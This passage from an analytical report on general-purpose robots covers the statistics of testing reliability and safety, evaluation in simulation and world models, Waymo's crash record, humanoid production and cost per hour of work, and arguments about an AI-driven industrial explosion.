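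| Robots at work | Letting one person oversee several robots | More robots, in more varied jobs |
| Simulation | Building scenes, writing rewards, running many copies | Measuring how real objects slip, bend and break |
| World models | Generating variations of recorded scenes | Recording situations the model hasn't seen |

The work in the table that still depends on people is slow, but companies can speed it up by hiring more people. It would take a person 876 million hours to read a language model's training text. Recording people for that many hours would cost about $13 billion at $15 an hour, or $26 billion if half the recordings were unusable. Collecting 876 million hours in five years would take about 365,000 people filming 40 hours a month, about 90 times as many as Micro1 employs. Large AI companies could afford this, but they would probably first want stronger evidence that so much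 video would produce a capable robot.

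## Testing whether a robot is reliable and safe

Before an employer or a household can depend on a robot, somebody has to find out how often it fails, whatever data it learned from. A product has to do the same task hundreds of times a day for years, while a demonstration needs only one good attempt. Hindustan Times notes that dust, grease and outdoor conditions make reliable operation harder.

Videos are poor evidence of reliability. Second Thoughts points out that a clip may show the one attempt in 100 that worked, or a scene arranged to avoid what the robot can't do. Long unedited runs are better evidence. Rivière and Denain describe a humanoid from the company Figure that sorted packages on camera for an hour, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. That is a strong result for a demonstration, but a robot that handled 1,000 packages a day at 95% accuracy would leave 50 for a person to fix, while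 a robot with 99.9% accuracy would leave one.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job has $k$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and any failure ruins the job. The robot then completes the job successfully with probability $p^k$. With 100 steps and a 99% success rate on each, that is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
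|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki predicted that robots could handle objects at human speed with at least 90% reliability by the end of 2026. Even at 90% reliability, a robot would complete ten tasks in a row only about a third of the time. Understanding AI reports that robot models aren't yet reliable enough to complete sequences of tens or hundreds of different subtasks.

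The formula underestimates how often a robot will finish a task if it can recover from mistakes. Suppose a robot notices 80% of its failed steps and gets one more try at each, with the same 99% chance of success. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.2%, as if the robot had made about one fifth as many mistakes, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 81%. Retrying doesn't help with mistakes that the robot can't undo, such as breaking a glass.

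### The rule of three

A robot that has never failed in a test may still fail fairly often, because even an unreliable robot sometimes has a good run. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ clean attempts in a row is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $f$ is the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

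The approximation works because $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$ when $f$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The goal for ENPIRE's agents in the pin-insertion task was 50 straight successes, but a robot that achieves this could still fail nearly 6% of the time, at 95% confidence. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. To be likely to pass such a test, a robot has to be much more reliable than the standard. One that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure, while one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has a 74% chance.

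On the *RoboDojo* benchmark, each attempt took 67 seconds, including the reset. A longer chore, such as clearing a table, might take ten minutes. With robots running day and night, the tests would take this long:

| Reliability to show | Clean attempts | One robot, 67 seconds each | One robot, 10 minutes each | 50 robots, 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 6 hours | 2 days | 1 hour |
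| 99.9% | 3,000 | 2 days | 3 weeks | 10 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 7 months | 4 days |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 8 months | 6 years | 6 weeks |

Extra robots help much more with testing than with research, because each test attempt can run without waiting for the result of another. A company with 50 robots could show 99.9% reliability on a ten-minute chore overnight. But testing has to start over whenever developers change the policy, at least for any behavior the change could affect.

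The attempts also have to be independent and resemble real use. Clearing the same table 3,000 times shows only that a robot can clear that table. Suppose it succeeds in all 100 attempts in each of 30 different kitchens. If failures depend mostly on the kitchen, the effective sample size is 30, and the robot could still fail consistently in one new kitchen out of ten. Running 50 robots at once in one laboratory saves a lot of time but doesn't increase the number of kitchens tested.

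### Rare injuries and slow wear

Suppose buyers want evidence that a home robot seriously injures someone less than once in 10 million hours of use. This isn't an especially strict standard, since a million robots working three hours a day at that rate would still cause about 110 serious injuries a year. By the rule of three, the evidence would require 30 million hours of use without a serious injury. A hundred robots running nonstop would need 34 years to reach that total. Reaching it in a week would take nearly 180,000 robots running nonstop, all around people before anyone knew whether they were safe.

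Engineers can avoid some of this testing by making harm physically unlikely. If a gripper can't close hard enough to break a finger, they don't need millions of hours of operation to measure how often it does. They can also stage dangerous situations, for example by rolling a child-sized dummy into the robot's path, though this only works for hazards that someone has thought of.

Wear is hard to speed up for a different reason. It has to build up on a single robot, so running a thousand robots for a week each shows very little about how one will hold up in its third year. Reflex, a robot company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. A joint that moves every three seconds for 20 hours a day takes a little over two years to bend its wires that often. A test rig that bends a wire five times a second takes about 46 days,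 so companies can test single parts fairly quickly, but it is much harder to reproduce how grease, heat, loosening screws and an ageing battery act together.

### How success rates become inflated

A mediocre policy can reach a high success rate if the robot is allowed to retry, as with ENPIRE's 99%, which allowed up to eight tries. Such a figure is much more informative if the developer also reports how many tries the robot needed.

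Tests in which a person resets the scene after each attempt can overstate a robot's reliability, because they leave out the effects of earlier failures. If the robot spills a glass of water, someone wipes it up and puts the glass back before the next attempt. In a home, the robot has to continue on a wet floor. It can therefore perform better in 100 separate attempts than in one long shift of 100 tasks.

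Developers can also make a policy look more reliable than it is by stopping the test after a run of successes. A policy that fails 5% of the time takes about 240 attempts on average to produce 50 straight successes, so a laboratory that keeps testing will eventually see such a run. A similar problem arises when a laboratory tests many policies and reports the best score, as Yu found in simulation.

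Finally, developers choose the conditions for their own tests. Rivière and Denain think many demonstrations depend on controlled setups, a narrow range of objects and a lot of resetting. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, the policies tested were highly sensitive to the position of the camera on the robot's wrist and did best when objects were about half a metre away. A test with a perfectly mounted camera and objects at that distance would overstate how well the same policy works after a few months in a warehouse.

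### Sharing real robots

Researchers usually judge a robot policy on 20 to 30 real attempts, according to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026). That is too few for a precise estimate. If a policy succeeds in 20 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 93%. Reliably telling a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes roughly 290 attempts with each.

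Sharing the work is one way to get more attempts. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organized tests at seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene, chooses a task and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better. A statistical model turns 612 such comparisons into a ranking. To check the method, the researchers also ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 attempts in total, and ranked the policies on those results. For the same number of attempts, the shared method came closer to this exhaustive ranking than conventional testing did.

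Sharing gives more variety, but it still takes a huge number of attempts to rank policies that perform similarly. When Badithela and colleagues analyzed RoboArena data on seven policies, 5,106 attempts were enough to identify the worst two but not to confidently order the other five, whose average progress scores ranged from 40% to 46%. The leaderboard's own method ranked all seven after 2,450 attempts, but the ranking was different after 5,106. AnyRank concentrates attempts on the pairs of policies that are hardest to tell apart. In the best case, it needed about half as many real attempts as another method with the same statistical guarantee, though on artificial data the saving was sometimes only a few percent.

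Public leaderboards also attract cheating. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams that volunteered to assess policies for RoboArena often didn't complete all their assigned evaluations.

### Testing in simulation and in generated video

Simulated tests need no robots or resets, so the main question is whether their results match those of real tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) checked three simulators against 1,115 real attempts by five policies on nine tabletop tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026) made a similar comparison using simulated versions of real scenes, and *RoboLab* compared its scores with RoboArena's.

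World models replace the programmed physics with generated video. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a world model the opening images of RoboArena tests. Each policy chose movements, the world model generated what the cameras would see next, and the cycle repeated for 30 seconds. GPT-4o then scored the policy's progress. Repeating the benchmark for eight policies took only 100 chip-hours on H100s. *ProWorld* (2026) compared three world models on the same 12 combinations of policy and task.

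In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the real results and 0 means none.

| Substitute for real tests | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three simulators in *A Practical Recipe* | Order of five policies | 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 |
| The best of those, after light extra training of the policies in it | Order of five policies | 0.88 |
| *SimFoundry* | Success rates | 0.91 |
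| *RoboLab* | Order of four policies | 1.00 |
| *RoboLab* | Scores of the same four | 0.68 |
| *RoboWorld* | Scores of eight policies | 0.99 |
| Three world models in *ProWorld* | Success rates | 0.33, 0.67 and 0.95 |
| World model in *AnyRank* | Six policies of similar quality | 0.05 |
| World model in *AnyRank*, adapted to folding a towel | Policies for that task | 0.89 |

The best of these results are very good, but agreement depends heavily on how different the policies are. A policy that works is easy to tell from one that barely moves the right object, and a few such cases can produce a correlation near 1. With only four policies, a simulator would get the order right by luck one time in 24. The 0.05 result is for six policies that real tests could hardly tell apart either. Developers face the same kind of comparison when they want to know whether this week's version is better than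 last week's.

Agreement also depends on what researchers change in the test. One simulator in *A Practical Recipe* ranked the policies perfectly when researchers reworded the instructions, but had zero agreement when they changed the lighting or blurred the image.

World models tend to be too optimistic about bad policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary ones often turn a failed grasp into a success, as if the object had jumped into the gripper. Its own version, which had extra training to prevent this, cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. Even in *ProWorld*, the line that best fits the results puts a policy that never succeeds at about 11%. (The error can go the other way, since a Google DeepMind world model based on the video generator Veo predicted success rates that were too low.)

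World models are even less reliable at predicting how policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on pairs of nearly identical scenes. In each pair, the policy succeeded less often in one scene than in the other, for instance because a basket had moved. On one set of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the predictions understated the drop. A developer who relied on them could conclude that a robot was ready for homes where it would fail. Jeon and colleagues add that long tasks with sustained contact remain difficult to simulate, because the generated objects have to stay consistent.

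An evaluator with an average error of 7 percentage points is good enough to discard weak policies early, which saves a lot of robot time, but it can't tell 99% reliability from 99.9%. A good world model also saves few real attempts when developers want a statistical guarantee from real tests. In the towel-folding test, using the model's predictions to plan the real attempts reduced their number from 204 to 195.

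Generated video may be most valuable for finding dangerous behavior. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, added hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace and let the policy act in the resulting video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. It also closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers then built both scenes with real props and saw the same behavior. This kind of search can reveal unsafe behavior much faster than ordinary use would, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, especially when episodes last only eight seconds.

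### What driverless cars needed

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of robots working among the public. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in February 2023 Waymo discussed the safety record of its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). A million miles is far too few to judge the risk of serious injury. By Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers in the same areas have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so they would drive a million miles without one about 81% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that a car is better than this takes about 14 million miles with no such crash.

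Waymo has since collected far more than that, with 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The analysis is Waymo's own, but companies must report these crashes to the federal government, and Waymo publishes the data. Waymo also adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive and, in the first row, for crashes that people don't report. IIHS, an institute funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless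 miles. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets.

The human benchmark excludes freeways, however, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow, so the record is weak evidence about how safe the cars are on freeways or icy roads.

This is consistent with the injury record, but it suggests that a system can drive well for hundreds of millions of miles in one setting and still have serious gaps in another. It also suggests that injury counts leave out dangerous behavior when no one happens to get hurt.

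### Why indoor robots differ from cars

Showing that a slow indoor robot is safe and reliable shouldn't require 17 years of development and 270 million miles. A two-tonne car at 30 miles an hour has about 180,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 60-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second has 30. Many robot failures also do little harm. If a robot drops one sock in 20, the owner can pick it up. A warehouse can also keep people out of the robot's area altogether. Companies can therefore start selling robots for low-risk work long before they have evidence about rare injuries, and gather that evidence from the robots in use.

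In other ways, robots are harder to test than cars. A car in trouble can usually brake or pull over, but Second Thoughts points out that a robot that freezes might leave something on the stove, trip the person it is helping, or topple over. Cars also drive safely mostly by avoiding contact, while a robot that cooks or helps someone out of bed has to touch things all the time. There is also no good human benchmark for household robots. Governments count crashes and miles driven, but nobody counts injuries per hour of dishwashing, so it is unclear how safe a robot would have to be to match a person.

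A tall robot can also be dangerous at low speed because it can fall over. If the 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 410 joules, nearly 14 times the robot's kinetic energy while walking.

### Safety standards

Existing safety standards mostly cover machines that don't fall over when they stop. ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots, in February. According to The Robot Report, the revision added clearer guidance and new classifications. But IEEE (2025), the engineering association, says most robot standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable without moving, and don't account for how humanoids walk.

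The British standards body BSI explains where balancing robots fall through the gaps:

| Standard | Covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Doesn't address the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that actively balance |
| ISO 13482 | Robots outside industry, including in homes | Doesn't address industrial workplaces |

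The usual emergency stop cuts a robot's power. This generally makes an arm on a fixed base safer, but it can make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button. A balancing robot needs another safe state, such as crouching or lowering itself to the floor, and must be able to reach it even when part of its control system has failed.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It was a committee draft by mid-2026. Novanta, which supplies robot parts and is helping to draft the standard, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should appear around mid-2028 if the work stays on schedule. A second part, on installing the robots for particular uses, will follow.

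Even then, the new standard will cover only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes household robots, for which it refers to standards such as ISO 13482. Factories and warehouses will therefore probably get clear rules for humanoids well before places like homes, hospitals and shops, where much of the work that general-purpose robots could add is done.

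## Building, installing and paying for robots

Once one robot can do a job reliably, a developer can copy the software to similar robots in minutes. The effect on the economy then depends on how many such robots exist, what an hour of their work costs, and whether employers and governments will accept them.

### Current output and planned factories

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two, with research firms giving lower counts than Chinese industry groups. *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026) gives the lowest count, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard) gives a similar one from Counterpoint, another research firm. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a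 higher figure from a Chinese industry alliance, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest, from an industry committee.

| Who counted | Shipped in the first half of 2026 | Forecast for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | About 60,000 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 worldwide | Over 50,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers | – |
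| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 from Chinese makers | – |

An official at China's industry ministry expects the country to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to China Daily's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). The Chinese totals may cover more kinds of machine, or robots that makers keep for their own use. The two research firms roughly agree, so 50,000 to 60,000 seems the safest estimate for 2026.

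Few of these robots do ordinary physical work. According to Counterpoint figures reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026), 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots in six months. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but it probably counts paid performances as commercial.

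Tesla's plans far exceed these numbers. In October 2026 it announced early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, where it has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year. Elon Musk expects reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer", according to Owens (2026) in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. Tesla is also building a line in Texas with a planned capacity of 10 million a year, according to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides*. But the company hasn't said how many robots it has made, and Tesla Mag's *Optimus* puts the first deliveries to outside customers near the end of 2027.

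Preparing the factory building may take less time than working out how to make the robots. Tesla dismantled the old car lines at Fremont in 46 days, but its engineers still have about 10,000 parts and production details to sort out, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

### Hands, joints, magnets and batteries

A humanoid can have more than 40 separately driven joints, compared with at most seven in a conventional factory arm (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain*, 2026). Building a million such humanoids a year would take more than 40 million sets of motors, gears, bearings and sensors.

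Hands are the hardest part of a humanoid robot to build. Tesla's management says this of Optimus, and *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, calls flexible hands the biggest bottleneck. A hand with 24 joints costs more than $70,000, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *70.000 Dollar für eine Hand*. *Humanoid robots 2026*, a 2026 study by the consultancy Roland Berger, projects that the hands of an advanced humanoid will cost about $1,400 by 2035, presumably with a simpler design and much larger production volumes. It also finds that advanced hands currently last less than a year in large-scale use.

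Other parts have their own problems:

- **Joints.** In their own tests, Bezold and colleagues found that two-legged humanoids suffered from wear, heat and wasted energy. Roland Berger estimates that the cost of critical systems such as actuators, the units that move the joints, has to fall by 50–90%.
- **Precision screws.** Some joints use these to turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Making more of them requires high-precision grinding machines, which are scarce.
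- **Magnets.** Most humanoid motors contain permanent magnets, and limits on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets are an unsolved problem for Tesla.
- **Batteries.** A charge lasts two to eight hours. This is the easiest problem to work around, since a robot can swap batteries.

Suppliers could make far more of most of these parts, but they hesitate to build capacity without firm orders. Roland Berger says most second-tier suppliers are still testing and need at least one to two years to reach mass production. Robot makers aren't in a strong position to reassure suppliers. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that much of the industry is cutting prices while still unprofitable, though some suppliers of hands are doing better.

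### What an hour of robot work costs

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to Hindustan Times. Some of the fall probably reflects a shift in sales toward the child-sized G1, which costs around $13,500. But comparable robots have also become much cheaper. A research humanoid cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs around $50,000.

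The price matters less than the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour. If a robot costs $P$ and works for $L$ hours before it wears out, that cost is

$$C = \frac{P/L + r + w/n}{s}$$

where $r$ is the hourly cost of repairs, energy and computing, $w$ is a supervisor's hourly pay, $n$ is the number of robots per supervisor, and $s$ is the robot's speed compared with a person's.

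A $50,000 robot that lasts 15,000 hours, or about two years at 20 hours a day, costs about $3.30 per hour of operation. If it works at a quarter of human speed, it takes four hours to do what a person does in one, so that work costs about $13 before repairs, energy and supervision. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Favorable case | Cost | Unfavorable case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
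| Price | $20,000 | $5 | $100,000 | $27 |
| Working life | 30,000 hours | $7 | 5,000 hours | $40 |
| Speed | Same as a person | $3 | A tenth of a person's | $33 |
| Supervision at $20 an hour | One person per 20 robots | $17 | One person per robot | $93 |

The result depends most on how much supervision the robot needs. With one supervisor per robot, the employer pays for four hours of a person's time to get done what a person could do in one, so it would be better to have the supervisor do the job. Speed matters second most, because a faster robot also spreads every other cost over more work.

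Electricity adds only about 30 cents per hour of human work for a robot that draws 500 watts at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Repairs cost more, since a $10,000 pair of hands that lasts 5,000 hours adds $8. Including these costs and one supervisor per 20 robots, the total is about $26. That is more than the $22.88 that workers in exposed jobs earn on average, which helps explain why Anthropic found robots competitive on cost in so few tasks. The total would fall to $13 if the robot worked at half of human speed instead of a quarter.

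Computing could cost far more than the hardware if a frontier model chooses the robot's every movement. In Robocurve's improved bottle test, running GPT-6 Astra cost $12.72 for about four minutes of work, or roughly $190 an hour. Routine work therefore needs either a small control model running on the robot or much cheaper frontier models.

Roland Berger projects that robots priced at $20,000 to $30,000 will cost about $2 an hour to operate. If a robot worked at a quarter of human speed, it would cost about $8 to do what a person does in an hour. Better software could cut costs a lot even if hardware prices stopped falling, because it can make robots faster and reduce the need for supervision.

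### Remote operators

Companies can use robots that aren't fully autonomous if people can take over remotely, as 1X's staff do with its home robot. Hindustan Times reports that some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles. If each robot has its own operator, paid $4 an hour, the $50,000 robot costs about $29 to do the work a person does in an hour. If the operator oversees four robots, the cost falls to about $17.

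Remote operation can move labor to where it is scarce, but it doesn't necessarily increase the total supply. If robots work at a quarter of human speed, an operator has to run more than four at once to get more done than by working in person. With four or fewer, remote operation may still be worthwhile because of wage differences or because the job is dangerous, but it doesn't raise the limit that physical work places on total output.

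### Installing robots and keeping them running

Humanoids are attractive mainly because they should fit into workplaces designed for people, but a buyer still needs charging equipment, safety measures and software that connects the robots to the machines around them. If preparing a site for four robots costs $200,000, that adds $50,000 per robot and doubles the hardware cost to about $27 per hour of human work. Spread over 50 robots, the same preparation adds only about $1 per hour. Large warehouses and factories can therefore afford much more preparation than a small workshop.

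Many early installations won't save money. Roland Berger suggests that makers run pilot projects of 10 to 50 robots to gather varied experience rather than to maximize productivity. Conventional machines can already do many of the simplest jobs, such as moving boxes between storage areas, but humanoids become more useful when the same robot can load a machine during one shift and work in the warehouse during the next.

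Robots with more joints also break down more often. Suppose each joint fails once every 50,000 hours on average. A robot with 40 joints would then have a failure every 1,250 hours, or about every nine weeks at 20 hours a day. A seven-joint arm with equally reliable joints would have one about once a year. The robotics researcher Sebastian Reitelshöfer warns that key parts of some humanoids can wear out within weeks under heavy loads, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten.

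A site with 100 of these 40-joint robots would have one or two failures a day, enough to justify an on-site technician. A home robot that works three hours a day would fail about once every 14 months, but its owner would have to wait for a repair. Light use makes durability less of a problem in homes, although homes are harder for the software to handle.

### Ten doublings

Going from 50,000 robots to 50 million is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). When the number of robots reaches 50 million therefore depends largely on how long each doubling takes.

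| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Counterpoint's growth in shipments over the past year | 5 years |
| 1.3 years | Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 500,000 shipments by 2030 | 13 years |
| About 2 years | UBS scenario to 2050 | About 20 years |
| 6 years | Most recent doubling of the world's robots, per Davidson and Hadshar | 60 years |

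In a UBS scenario reported by Industriemagazin, about 2 million humanoids are at work by 2035 and 300 million by 2050. The six-year doubling time is based mostly on conventional factory robots, a mature product, so it is probably too slow for humanoids. The six-month doubling time reflects growth from a tiny base, with demand still largely for research and entertainment, so it is unlikely to last for ten doublings.

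Fifty million robots working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed would do about as much work as 44 million full-time workers. Maintaining that fleet would take 25 million new robots a year if each lasted two years, or about 6 million if each lasted eight. Tesla's two planned lines, making 11 million robots a year between them, would sustain a fleet of only 22 million if each robot lasted two years.

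More production should also lower prices. Solar panels became about 20% cheaper with every doubling of total production. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price of a $50,000 robot to about $5,400. Davidson and Hadshar cite estimates for other industries in which halving the cost took from one to ten doublings. At the slowest of those rates, the robot would still cost $25,000 after ten doublings.

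### The argument for an industrial explosion

Growth could become much faster if robots built more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this an industrial explosion. Today, a company that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to work with them. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all skilled work, they could also mine materials, assemble robots, and build the factories, power plants and chips that more robots need, so human labor would no longer limit how fast industry grows.

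In their simple example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and 75% of them work on building more factories. The stock grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles in

$$2 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.75} \approx 2.5 \text{ years.}$$

Damon Binder, writing in AI Frontiers, makes a more detailed estimate using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in under two years allowing for construction delays. It would grow faster than today's economy mostly because it would reinvest more of its output. The US now consumes about four fifths of what it produces because it lacks the workers to staff more factories. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, Binder estimates that output would double every 20 months.

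The argument depends on robots doing nearly every job in the chain, including mining, construction and repairs. Binder replies that a few missing tasks wouldn't matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. By the same reasoning, if people had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold. Both figures hold only if everyone can learn the remaining jobs, an optimistic assumption for skilled trades.

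Robots also have to earn enough to pay for their replacements. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as a person earning $50,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run. At human speed, it would pay for itself in less than six months. At a quarter of that speed, it would take 2.7 years. A robot that lasts 15,000 hours would wear out before then, after 1.7 years of nonstop work.

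The argument is convincing about what would happen once robots were fast, durable and able to do almost any physical job, but it gives little reason to expect explosive growth before then. Manufacturers can still expand robot production quickly in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a billion humanoids a year would be about ten times the number of cars the world makes, but that each would weigh about a tenth as much as a car, so the total weight would be similar. Raw manufacturing capacity is therefore less of an obstacle than precision parts.

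### Materials, energy, land and construction time

Copper could run short eventually, but not at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar power to raise the world's energy supply tenfold would take 2 billion tonnes of copper, and known and estimated deposits hold 6.6 billion. A 100-fold increase would take about 20 billion tonnes, but they expect better mining and substitutes to fill the gap. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would slow growth, so the economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

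Energy is a more serious constraint in the early years. Fifty million robots drawing 500 watts each would use 25 gigawatts, about as much as 25 large nuclear reactors produce, and the factories and data centers that support them would need power too. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and another two years to double again.

Construction limits growth to a similar pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. An early doubling time of one to three years therefore looks plausible once robots are capable enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider much faster rates possible later, citing fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, but such rates would require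 entirely different ways of making things.

Land is scarce mainly where people want to live or where the power grid has spare capacity. The Economist, in the translation published by Infobae, expects land and energy prices to influence where companies put factories more once wages matter less. Both prices depend heavily on whether local residents and governments allow new construction.

### Resistance from workers and governments

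Driverless cars have spread more slowly than the technology allows, partly because local authorities have been reluctant and taxi drivers have opposed them. The Economist thinks robots could face harsher hostility because they affect many more occupations, though probably not enough to stop them. Governments could also reserve some jobs for people, as Bill Gates has proposed. Robots may meet less resistance in homes, since few people will protest if one loads their dishwasher. Even so, the experts The Economist cites expect the first million humanoids to take 5 to 15 years to reach American homes.

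Trade restrictions are a more immediate obstacle for American buyers, because Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoids. Roland Berger says that US supply-chain rules could exclude Chinese suppliers of 13 critical components and that such controls make critical components two to three times as expensive.

Binder argues, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, that competition would eventually overcome resistance to robots, because a country that allowed them would soon have a much larger industry than one that didn't. This is persuasive for factories, which can move abroad and export what they make, but much weaker for hospitals, building sites and homes, where the work has to happen locally. A country that banned robot nurses wouldn't lose its hospitals to a neighbor, so restrictions on such work could last for a long time.

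## How far faster robot research would bring the economic effects forward

Before robots can do much more of the economy's physical work, developers have to make one that does it well, and manufacturers then have to build tens of millions. AI tools speed up parts of development a lot, but so far do little to speed up manufacturing. How many years they save depends on how long each stage would otherwise take.

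### Speeding up part of the work

If AI makes a share $s$ of development $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, development as a whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With $s = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, the gain is only about 1.8, because the other half still takes as long as before.

| Share of development that AI speeds up | 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
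|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |

Making 80% of development five times as fast saves more time than making half of it instant. So how much of the work on real robots AI can replace matters more than how much faster AI agents get at writing code.

The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it treats the slow part as fixed. Suppose development would take eight years, and AI makes half of it five times as fast. That leaves 4.8 years, including four years of work on real robots and hardware. Halving those four years, by buying more robots or choosing trials better, would save another two years. Doubling the speed of the AI-accelerated work would save only about five months.

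### From one capable robot to 50 million

Suppose that after the eight years of development in this example, the robot fleet doubles every year for ten years, growing from 50,000 to about 50 million. Without AI's help, it takes 18 years in total to reach that number. If AI makes half of the development five times as fast, it takes about 15. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, and the fivefold speed-up is a guess. Claude sped up the programming of a robot dog by much more than that, but agents have sped up harder robot tasks less.

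The table reruns the example with other doubling times, and with 90% of development open to the fivefold speed-up.

| Share of development sped up | Development | Total, fleet doubling every 6 months | Total, every year | Total, every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 13 years | 18 years | 28 years |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 9.8 years | 14.8 years | 24.8 years |
| 90% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years | 12.2 years | 22.2 years |

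Speeding up half of robot development saves 3.2 years, however fast the robot fleet doubles. That is a quarter of the wait if the fleet doubles every six months, but only a ninth if it doubles every two years. Shortening the doubling time from a year to six months saves five years, so faster production saves more time than faster research if AI can speed up only half of development. If AI can speed up 90% of it, faster research saves 5.8 years, slightly more than faster production.

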